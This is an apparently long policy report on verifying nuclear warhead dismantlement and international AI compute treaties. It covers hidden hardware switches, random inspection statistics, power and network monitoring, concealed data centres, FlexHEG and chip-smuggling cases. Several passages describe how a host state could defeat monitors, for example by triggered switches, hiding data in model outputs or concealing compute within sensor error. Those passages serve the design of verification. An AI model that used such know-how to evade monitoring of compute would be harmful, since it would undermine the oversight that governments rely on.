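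An information barrier lets an instrument measure the radiation from an inspected object but shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Some barriers check for agreed attributes, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from deployed missiles.

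The barrier also hides the evidence the inspector would use to check the measurement. The physicist Alexander Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design the machine to show a green light whenever the host wants.

The host could use a hidden switch to make the equipment give false results. Tolk (2007) warns in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that performance testing will not find one. A test shows only how the machine behaves during the test, and the switch can be set to respond to something the tester doesn't provide, such as a certain date, a radio signal or the radiation from a real warhead. If the trigger were a secret 64-bit code, an inspector trying a million codes a second would need about 290,000 years, on average, to find it.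 Vavrek and colleagues compare such triggers to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars limited their emissions properly only when their software recognised an official test.

Realistic tests are difficult because the test object would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the measurement would take place in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how an inspector could put a known sample into the machine without the host knowing which sample it was.

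An inspector can't rely on a machine's own report of what software it is running. Tolk (2007) points out in *Cryptography for Information Barriers* that a compromised computer will display whatever checksum the inspector expects. He suggests giving the suspect computer and a trusted one the same key and having each compute a checksum that depends on both the key and the software. A new key each time would prevent the suspect computer from using stored answers, but with enough spare memory it could keep a clean copy of the approved software and compute the right checksum from that.

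### Choosing among identical machines

An inspector who can't find a hidden switch by testing the machine can take it apart. But nobody can use a dismantled machine for an inspection, and after an inspection the host won't release the machine because it may have recorded a warhead's secrets.

Choosing at random between identical machines avoids this problem. In the procedure that MacArthur and colleagues propose, the two sides design the instrument together and the host certifies several copies. The inspector then chooses one copy to use and at least one to take home and dismantle. Any others go into storage under joint seal. A host that has altered some of the copies can't know which ones the inspector will take home.

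In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) consider the reverse case, in which the inspector supplies n copies and the host takes apart all but two. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at 2/[n(n − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten copies. This is the chance that the two remaining copies are the only two altered ones. A single altered copy among ten would remain one time in five, though a disagreement between the two remaining copies might reveal it.

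The random choice of machines has to come before the first secret measurement, and afterwards each side must make sure nobody swaps the chosen machines. Random choice also fails if every copy has the same flaw and dismantling doesn't reveal it. MacArthur and colleagues add that people often invoke the method without working out its practical details.

### Trusted copies and joint design

To recognise an altered part, an inspector must compare it with a trustworthy one, often called a golden copy. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to tamper with. Where possible, he would buy enough critical chips to last the life of the treaty, preferably from one production batch. He would also anonymously buy the compilers, the programs that turn source code into working software.

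Inspectors can then compare the host's parts with the golden copies using X-rays and microscopes. This works well for circuit boards but badly for modern chips. Kowitt and colleagues note that an information barrier may contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to show. A Princeton team writing in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, leaving the wiring and transistor layout unchanged. No inspection method at the time could reliably detect this.

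The two sides can design equipment together to avoid "black boxes", parts that only one side understands. Britain and Norway began such a project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that the project produced two prototypes. One detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and the other was meant to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The project published the circuit diagrams and software.

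Joint design lets the host study the shared plans in secret and look for ways to cheat, and the Princeton team saw no way to prevent this. The host is also likely to supply the parts. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) describe how a Russian weapons laboratory evaluated a trusted processor from Sandia and then developed its own, so even close cooperation may not persuade a state to rely on the other side's hardware.

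*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer Sandia design in which the host provides the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector provides its firmware. Each side also supplies its own unit for receiving the result. The host can be fairly sure that the hardware has no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows what the firmware is supposed to do. But the firmware still runs on the host's hardware, which could contain a switch that changes the result.

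### Electronics simple enough to check

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the machine so simple that it had almost nowhere to hide a switch. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit. A processor this weak leaves little room for hidden software. Its designers in the 1970s are also unlikely to have planned a way to cheat in an inspection that nobody had yet thought of.

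The machine records about 262,000 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares the totals with a template. It clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in tests that measured each 150 times. Glaser, Barak and colleagues later reported in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020) that all 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball matched the template. This showed that the method accepts a genuine object, but not that it would reject a plutonium fake. They also stored the template on a punched card, so the host could cover the card with a mask and reveal only selected numbers.

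A host could still put a modern chip in an old chip's package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for this by examining the parts with high-resolution X-ray microscopes or confirming their age. The inspector also has to check the software and two custom circuit boards.

Kowitt and colleagues removed all the software. Their barrier has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors and single transistors, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal that might contain secrets. Inspectors could X-ray or test each part. In a laboratory trial, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium by about six standard deviations. The samples were flat plates, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether the circuit can detect an object made of the right material in the wrong shape. They also haven't worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply and the cables.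 The circuit's simplicity makes it inflexible, since measuring something new means physically adjusting or rebuilding it.

### Measuring without recording the secret

An information barrier has to protect a secret that the instrument has already recorded, whereas in a zero-knowledge measurement the instrument never records the secret in readable form.

The Princeton team explains this with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets, each of which should contain 100 marbles minus the number in one cup. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in each and doesn't learn how many were in the cups. If the cups differ, he has at least a 50 per cent chance of finding a wrong total, whatever she put in the buckets.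 Over five rounds, his chance of catching her rises to about 97 per cent.

In the warhead version, a trusted warhead and the object under inspection take the place of the cups. The host loads two sets of neutron detectors with the negative of the image that the warhead should produce, and the inspector chooses which set to use with which object. A neutron beam then passes through each object. If the objects match and the host has been honest, the beam fills in the negatives and leaves two uniform images. The detectors can be vials of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so the host has no electronics in which to hide a switch. Neutron counts vary randomly, and this variation could reveal information about the warhead, so the host includes random variation in the preloaded counts. The total then varies in the same way for any warhead.

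The inspector can examine the detectors afterwards, a great advantage over an information barrier. But the method shows only that two objects match, so the inspector still needs one genuine warhead for comparison. And if an honest host mixed up the detectors, the resulting image could reveal part of the warhead's design.

A related method from MIT puts a foil of secret composition in the beam and records only one number per measurement. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, tested how much a series of such numbers could reveal, and reconstructed simple layered spheres from 1,030 simulated readings. They left out the foil and assumed a sphere with a known centre, so their result doesn't show that the full method would reveal an object's design. It still gives the host a reason to limit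 the number of readings, although the inspector would want more of them to catch a fake.

### Random challenges

Ordinary tests may miss a hidden switch, but random ones may set it off by accident. Vavrek and colleagues adapted a software-testing technique called differential fuzz testing, which runs two systems on the same random inputs and compares their behaviour. Before handing over a radiation detector, the inspector measures a known source many times with random settings, including random dates and times on the detector's clock. The inspector keeps the sequence secret and repeats it when the detector comes back. If the results have changed by more than chance would explain, someone may have altered the detector.

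The researchers tried this on a detector whose software they had modified to cheat. One version added 10 per cent to the radiation counts during the hour of a planned inspection, which would let a host remove a tenth of the nuclear material. Of the 100 random tests, 38 raised an alarm. The other version adjusted any total that differed from the expected one, and 70 of the 100 tests raised an alarm.

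The chance of detecting the switch depends on how often it responds. If it responds to a fraction f of the settings, N random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − f)^N. A hundred tests with random dates will almost certainly detect a switch that works one day a week, but they will miss one that works for a single hour in the year about 99 per cent of the time. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a switch triggered by weapons material would never respond to the caesium source they used. Temperature changes can cause false alarms, and the method may be of little use for information barriers, which reveal only a few bits.

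In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) extended the method to detectors that the inspector had never tested before handing them over. They compared the suspect detector with another in the inspector's laboratory, and could detect cheating even when the two came from different manufacturers. But the attack in this study was much cruder, giving each count a 50 per cent chance of being duplicated. The researchers also identified the altered results by eye, because normal differences between detectors made a simple alarm threshold unworkable.

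### How much experience is there?

| Method | Most advanced use so far |
|---|---|
| Signed sensor data | Test-ban monitoring stations |
| Host examination of the inspector's equipment | Real inspections under New START |
| Information barriers | Prototypes, and one showing to foreign visitors |
| Joint design | Prototypes |
| Random choice of machines | Procedures proposed, practical details little studied |
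| Vintage electronics | Laboratory tests, including with plutonium |
| Analogue circuit | Laboratory test with uranium plates |
| Zero-knowledge measurement | Laboratory proof of concept |
| Random physical challenges | Laboratory tests on a few detectors |

The United States has used radiation templates since 1994 to identify plutonium parts at its own Pantex weapons plant, where the operator had no reason to deceive itself. It also once certified an information barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors. According to Glaser and colleagues, the visitors had no means of authenticating the barrier. International exercises have included a 2022 demonstration of ways to give both sides confidence in hardware, software and data.

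Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, no information barrier had satisfied both the host and the inspector. Kowitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no state had yet tried to verify another's dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. None of the methods for authenticating a warhead has therefore been tested against a government with a real reason to cheat.

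### What carries over to AI chips?

Simmons's division of keys is the easiest method to apply to AI chips. A server could contain signing units from the host, the inspector and a neutral state, so that no single government or chip maker could forge a report. As with the seismometer, signing protects the data only after they have been measured correctly, so if the AI chip sends all three units a false record of its work, they will all sign it.

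Random selection also suits AI chips, since a data centre has thousands of nearly identical ones and can spare a few. Inspectors could compare chips from the data centre with untouched chips of the same model to look for alterations made after the sale. They would be much less likely to find a switch that the factory had built into every chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, as many as about 19 million 6502 processors, and nobody can check them all individually.

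Random challenges would be easier with chips than with radiation measurements in one respect, because a chip can repeat a calculation exactly, while radiation counts always vary. An inspector could send the same calculations to a suspect chip and a trusted one and look for any difference. But a chip takes in so much data that its designers could choose a trigger for hidden behavior that random tests would practically never hit. The zero-knowledge comparison of two warheads also has no direct equivalent for chips, because showing that two chips match doesn't reveal what either has computed.

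Old or simple electronics could monitor an AI chip from outside, though they can't replace one. Inspectors measure a warhead with a separate instrument, which can be far simpler than the weapon. A control embedded in an AI chip loses this advantage because the chip is used to monitor itself. A separate device that measured a server's power use could be much simpler than the chip. So could the optical splitters that Cankaya and colleagues propose for monitoring network traffic, although the computers analysing the traffic would also need checking. Hidden routes around the splitters remain a problem, which MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* treats as critical to such monitoring.

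## How can a treaty be verified if some of its devices are defeated?

A treaty can work even if the host can defeat some of the devices that enforce it. The inspector has to notice when the host has defeated enough of them to matter, and needs some evidence that doesn't depend on them. Random inspections can reveal widespread tampering. Satellites, people and instruments separate from the chips can supply evidence even when the chips' own reports are false.

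### How many chips must an inspector check?

Suppose a host has 10,000 AI chips and has altered 500 of them, or 5 per cent. An inspector who picks a chip at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking an unaltered one. The chance of doing so 60 times in a row is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent, so 60 random checks will find at least one altered chip about 95 per cent of the time.

More generally, let f be the fraction of chips that the host has altered, and d the chance that an inspector who examines an altered chip recognises it. The chance that n checks expose the cheating is then about

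1 − (1 − f × d)^n.

| Altered chips out of 10,000 | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance that 60 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 95% |
| 500 | 50% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 50 | 50% | 14% |

The total number of chips hardly affects how many the inspector must check. If the host had altered 5 per cent of the chips, sixty checks would work just as well on a million chips as on 10,000. But the inspector needs many more checks when the altered fraction is small. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 50 altered chips among 10,000, the inspector would have to examine about 580.

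Random inspection is good at exposing large-scale cheating but often misses small-scale cheating, which is a serious weakness for some weapons. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, studied how inspection craft could look for nuclear warheads hidden among the 7,852 satellites of SpaceX's Starlink network. Inspecting a random tenth of the satellites would give only a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one of five warheads, and a single explosion would immediately affect about a fifth of the low-orbit region.

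A few AI chips are much less dangerous, because training a large model takes a lot of computing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, 50 chips would need more than six years to reach that total. Five hundred chips would need less than eight months, but 60 checks would probably expose them.

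Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated how many inspections it would take to catch training runs of different sizes. In his scheme, each chip saves a short fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments. Inspectors compare the fingerprints on a sample of chips with the developer's training records, and examine the same chips for physical tampering. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run requires:

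| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

A government could have many companies each lend a few chips to a secret run, so an inspector who audited only one company would see just a small part of it. The inspector can instead sample chips from all the companies, but this takes more inspections. If the combined stock were 10 million chips, catching the largest run in the table would require about 6,000 inspections a year. Shavit thought an agency about the size of the IAEA could monitor runs of 10^25 operations or more. The work will grow if better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

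Inspectors also have to prevent the host from swapping in clean chips before an inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes that inspectors specify chips by serial number and visit at random times and at short notice. Between visits, video cameras would monitor data centres, storage sites and shipments.

Shavit accepts that owners can defeat a chip's own reports, but expects most hardware attacks to leave damage that an inspector can find. But a bypass that exploits a software flaw may leave no physical mark, and the €50 device that defeated server protections in 2025 left no trace. Against such attacks d could be close to zero, so extra checks would hardly help.

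### Two checks with the same flaw

If one check may miss an attack, the inspector can add another. Two independent checks that each miss 20 per cent of attacks together miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. A third such check would reduce this to 0.8 per cent, so each addition helps less than the last.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that multiplying the miss rates of two checks is valid only if the checks fail independently. If each check misses 20 per cent and one flaw causes all the failures of both, the pair still misses 20 per cent. If the shared flaw causes a quarter of each check's failures, the pair misses about 7 per cent.

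The same problem can affect random inspection. The 78 per cent in the first table assumes that the inspector has an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising each altered chip. If there is instead a 50 per cent chance that the inspector's microscope can show this kind of alteration at all, sixty checks will find an altered chip only about 48 per cent of the time. Even checking every chip wouldn't raise that figure above 50 per cent.

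A host also chooses its attacks deliberately. If it has discovered a flaw that the devices share, it will use it every time, so the inspector's real chance of missing the attack is 100 per cent. The percentages are useful when the inspector doesn't know what the host has discovered, but the inspector can learn little from them about a particular host.

Verification devices can share flaws that are easy to overlook. Anyone who has extracted the key that signs both a location report and a report on a chip's software can forge both, even though the two may seem to be separate evidence. Two power meters from one supplier may have the same hidden switch. The IAEA's practice of pairing a seal with a camera is a better model because the two devices work differently and are less likely to share a flaw.

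### A thousand false alarms a day

Each added check also produces false alarms. If inspectors check a million chips every day and each check wrongly reports a problem 0.1 per cent of the time, they will get 1,000 false alarms a day. Investigating these at two hours each would occupy 250 people full time. If ten of the chips had been altered and the check caught eight, fewer than 1 per cent of the day's alarms would be real.

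The inspector can reduce either the missed attacks or the false alarms by changing how two checks combine. In this table, each check misses 20 per cent of altered chips and the two fail independently:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Altered chips missed | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One check only | 20% | 1,000 |
| Either of two checks fails | 4% | 2,000 |
| Both checks fail | 36% | 1 |

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models computer networks in which any layer can raise an alarm, and treats the number of alerts human analysts can review as a limit on the whole system. A treaty body with a few hundred inspectors would face the same limit.

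Repeating a check helps because an altered chip usually stays altered. If a check that catches 80 per cent of altered chips were run daily for ten days, an altered chip would fail about eight times. Only about 45 in a million unaltered chips would fail twice or more, unless a fault made them fail repeatedly. Repeating the check this way delays the result by ten days.

Error rates for some of the proposed methods are unknown. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Programs that classify computing jobs have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in clouds where nobody was trying to deceive them. If such a program mislabelled 5 per cent of 10,000 honest jobs a day, inspectors would have to investigate 500 false alarms daily.

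A false accusation between rival states could also damage the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding in steps. The inspector would first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation or demand more intrusive checks at one site. Pausing a cluster and imposing partial penalties would come later.

### What survives a broken chip?

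Even if the host could falsify the reports from all of its AI chips, several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would still leave the inspector with some evidence, though how much varies by proposal.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and argue that a full version of any one of them could verify an agreement. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, one with network taps that copy data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure things such as power use. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

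If the layer inside the chips fails, the other five remain. Repairing it could mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. Separate monitoring devices are cheaper to replace, can be simpler than an AI chip, and can come from a supplier that the inspector trusts. Even so, Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to get around both kinds of technical layer until researchers make substantial progress.

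A sensor has to infer from outside what a chip is doing. The inspector would use a data centre's power use to estimate how much computing it had done, then check whether the declared work accounted for all of it. If the estimate were accurate to within 5 per cent, the owner of 10,000 H100s could hide the work of 500 of them. That is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations a year, enough to exceed the European threshold. The owner of 100,000 could hide ten times as much.

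The inspector also has to confirm that the declared work is genuine. One method is to rerun random segments of a training run on trusted computers and compare the results. Researchers have found ways to fake training records that pass simple versions of this test, so the test needs further safeguards. Rerunning also can't reveal work that the host never declared, which is why Baker and colleagues combine it with power sensors.

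Network taps would provide more detail. But recording all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary equipment, some of which is in the same package as the chips. If the traffic is encrypted, the inspector would also need the host's cooperation to read it.

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre and leaving the inside of the cluster alone. A device on the outgoing cables would compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, and send only these to the inspector, while the host kept the data. If the inspector later challenged a hash, the host would have to give the matching data to a secure checking facility. The AI chips play no part in producing this evidence, so the host could not alter the record by tampering with them.

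The host could still do forbidden work inside the building. The current design is meant to stop it from getting the results out unseen, but doesn't fully do so. The outputs of AI models vary slightly from run to run, and a host could hide data in that variation. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 40 megabits a second could leak this way in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would remove most of this capacity. Nobody has built the device yet, although a demonstration should cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

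*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes two schemes that could run side by side. In both, the host's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it. The host later sends the data to a neutral data centre that the two sides build and guard together. Programs there check that the data matches the commitments and look for violations of the rules, without showing the data to either side.

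In one scheme the host's processors produce the commitments, so a host that had defeated them could commit to false data. In the other, networking equipment produces the commitments, so the scheme would still work if the processors were defeated. Running both gives the inspector two roots of trust. But both schemes depend on the same neutral data centre and the same kind of physical inspection, so anyone who compromised that centre could defeat both at once.

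### Finding a data centre nobody declared

A host that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the treaty. Baker and colleagues estimate that a regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is about the same as its weakest part's. If inspectors would catch 96 per cent of cheating in declared data centres but find only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the host will build a hidden one, and more checks on the declared sites won't help.

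Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and concluded that enforcement is likely to fail first at hidden sites. They think inspectors can manage known chips because, in the worst case, inspectors can have power cut to the whole building, but they can't do this to a building they haven't found.

Satellites are the main way to search without the host's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

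Electricity records have similar limits. According to Ansari, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use roughly that much. A steady 10-megawatt load is easier to spot, but it could also belong to a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to conceal. If a host does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in 12 days. Four of the eight proposals set a fixed limit on training, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Reaching the highest limit would take 10,000 chips about three years, but 100,000 chips less than four months. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could therefore be tolerable for some time under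 a high limit, but not under a low one.

### People who might talk

Hidden data centres need builders, suppliers, engineers and managers, and any of them might talk. So might the technicians who alter chips. Baker and colleagues note that published papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, a way to report anonymously, and financial rewards.

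The chance that someone reveals a violation grows with the number of people who know about it, much as the chance of detection grows with the number of random inspections. If 50 people know and each has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. With ten people, it is about 18 per cent. A state can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and fewer people will need to know as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

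Harack and colleagues advise against making personnel checks a main support of a treaty, while Baker and colleagues count them as three full layers of verification. Harack and colleagues' caution seems right for a closed state with a small secret project. But personnel checks need no new hardware, and intelligence agencies can use some of them without the host's consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspections.

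| Evidence | Does it survive if the host controls its AI chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports signed by the chips | No | Everything depends on the chip |
| Power sensors | Yes | Too imprecise to find small amounts of work |
| Network taps between chips | Yes, if the inspector can read the traffic | Requires redesigned equipment |
| Hashes of traffic leaving the site | Yes | Hidden cables, and data concealed in outputs |
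| Rerunning declared work | Yes | Doesn't reveal undeclared work |
| Random physical inspection | Yes, if tampering leaves a mark | Small numbers of altered chips |
| Satellite images | Yes | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Yes | Small, loyal teams |

### The readiness gap

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on their readiness and their suitability for different kinds of agreement. He found that the mechanisms a treaty most needs tend to be the least mature. Counting operations on the chip, proving cryptographically how a model was trained, and switching chips off through built-in hardware still need research and development. A system in which several governments must sign before a training run can start is speculative. Many of the mechanisms that already work, such as cloud companies' billing records, suit a national regulator that can compel companies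 to cooperate.

Physical inspection is the clearest example of a verification method that a treaty needs and that inspectors could start using now. The obstacle is labour, since inspectors can't watch every chip continuously.

Ansari adopts an estimate that controls built into chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if development began at the end of 2026. He also expects the few countries that dominate chip making to lose their power to impose such controls as production spreads, perhaps as early as 2032 or as late as 2036. If they lose it by 2032, even the fastest programme would finish too late. These dates are rough, but they leave little time for delay.

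Controls outside the chip could arrive sooner. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install them within several months of focused effort, because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. That seems optimistic for a system that has to withstand a hostile state. Harack and colleagues are more cautious about verifying rules on data-centre computing as a whole, which they think states cannot do today but probably could after five years of serious work.

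A treaty could begin with a high limit on computing, a register of chips, physical inspections and power meters, then lower the limit as better instruments became available. Ansari recommends agreeing on standards for chip registers now. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export enforcement could serve as a trial for methods a treaty might use later.

### FlexHEG as a treaty tool

FlexHEG, a proposed sealed package that checks what an AI chip does, would help where outside monitoring is weakest. It would count operations directly, so the host couldn't hide 5 per cent of its computing in a power meter's margin of error. By accounting for all of a chip's work, it could also prove that the chip had not performed a forbidden computation. A chip that needed regular licence renewals would be of little use in a hidden data centre, so inspectors would have less need to find every site.

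States may refuse a mechanism that gives outsiders power over their computers. Ansari notes that the IAEA cannot switch off a country's reactors remotely, and that FlexHEG's designers doubted states would accept fully automatic enforcement.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the host's own designated chips issue the licences, and the inspector monitors everything those chips send. The inspector would learn of every licence but couldn't block any. This should be easier for a state to accept, but the inspector couldn't stop a violation.

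A state that makes its own AI chips, most obviously China, could leave FlexHEG out altogether. Ansari cites one assessment that China's chips are approaching recent Western designs and another that it remains generations behind in key manufacturing equipment. A treaty would have to cover the host's factories as well as its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inspection of chip factories as highly feasible within a year and a secret chip supply chain as very difficult to build. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think no secret factory could produce leading AI chips today, though secret factories may become a greater concern if less advanced chips become good enough for a violation.

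The host could build a hidden switch into every FlexHEG it makes, and inspecting the factory wouldn't rule this out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors review the designs and test a few finished chips chosen at random, but choosing them at random doesn't help if every chip has the switch.

FlexHEG would be more useful as an addition to inspections and outside monitoring than as a replacement for them. It would allow lower limits and fewer intrusions if it worked, and the inspector would still have the power readings, traffic records and physical checks if the host secretly defeated it.

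### Detection in time, and a response

The tamper-evidence standard that Ansari prefers for treaties is enough only if inspectors find the evidence before the host gains the advantage it wants, and if another state then acts.

The host that has altered 5 per cent of its chips might need three months to train a forbidden model. If inspectors spread their 60 checks evenly over a year, they would make 15 in that time and have a 54 per cent chance of finding an altered chip. If they made 60 checks every month, they would have a 95 per cent chance in the first month. The IAEA bases its inspection schedules partly on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon, and aims to detect missing separated plutonium within about a month.

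Late detection is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium may be able to get it back, but a finished model is a file that the host can copy and hide. Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and sampling continuously, so that inspectors have a chance of catching a training run before it finishes. This requires more inspections, because a smaller run uses less computing.

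The host may also cheat in stages. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits and a host that can violate the rules several times, and whose reward is largest when it has diverted enough material for a bomb. An inspector who used up a year's visits by June would leave the host free to cheat uninspected for the rest of the year. A treaty should therefore allow extra visits when cheating is suspected, in addition to routine ones.

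Investigation and diplomacy take time too. Suppose a forbidden run takes six months. If inspectors find an altered chip after one month and spend another confirming the alteration, and governments then take three months to agree on a response, only one month remains to stop the run.

Governments often take much longer to respond to a violation than inspectors take to detect it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Iran's nuclear programme as a case in which inspectors could identify violations but the consequences took decades. The IAEA depends on the UN Security Council for enforcement, and any permanent member of the Council can veto action. The United States and China both have a veto, so an inspectorate for an AI treaty with the same arrangement could do little against either.

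In a treaty between two powers, the side harmed by a violation can respond without a vote. Baker and colleagues list abandoning its own restraint, imposing sanctions or export controls, and even attacking the violator's data centre as possible responses. Abandoning restraint is the simplest, but it works only if the state can catch up. That might take years if the state had dismantled its own clusters, but it could restart them within weeks if it had kept them idle under seal.

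The treaty could also specify the first response in advance. If inspectors found an altered chip, the host would have to cut power to that data centre while they investigated. An honest host would lose a few days' computing to a false alarm. If a dishonest host refused to cut the power, the other side would know the same day.

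## What can embedded controls add to chip export enforcement?

Export agencies can study how smugglers have evaded controls, whereas treaty inspectors have to guess what a hostile government might do. Smugglers' known methods are mostly false paperwork, middlemen and swapped labels, and none of the cases described below is known to have involved extracting a key or altering a chip. A location check might therefore catch many of today's smugglers even if a state laboratory could defeat it. It wouldn't catch Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

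### How restricted chips reach China

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by naming smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as the ways around chip export rules (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing NVIDIA chips into China. He said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

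Many chips change hands several times. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives someone a chance to divert the chip.

The known cases vary widely in size. In 2025, federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly relabelled NVIDIA shipments with the name of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people affiliated with a Californian company with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The case involves $2.5 billion of servers, and a broker has since pleaded guilty, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s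 on China IPs* (2026). On 1 October, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025. American authorities are investigating whether it routed chips to Chinese companies, and Singapore is investigating alleged false declarations. Huang told the senators that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, but had stopped selling to it after inspectors could not access some shipments.

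C4ADS also searched public records for smaller transactions. It found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 more chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, through sellers without the proper credentials. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that these buyers paid, the 50 shipments would have held about nine chips each on average.

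A trader moving nine chips at a time can't pay millions of dollars to develop a bypass, but an operation as large as the $2.5 billion case could afford a laboratory. At the same price per chip, that case would be roughly 80,000 chips, far more than the 625 needed to break even in the earlier example.

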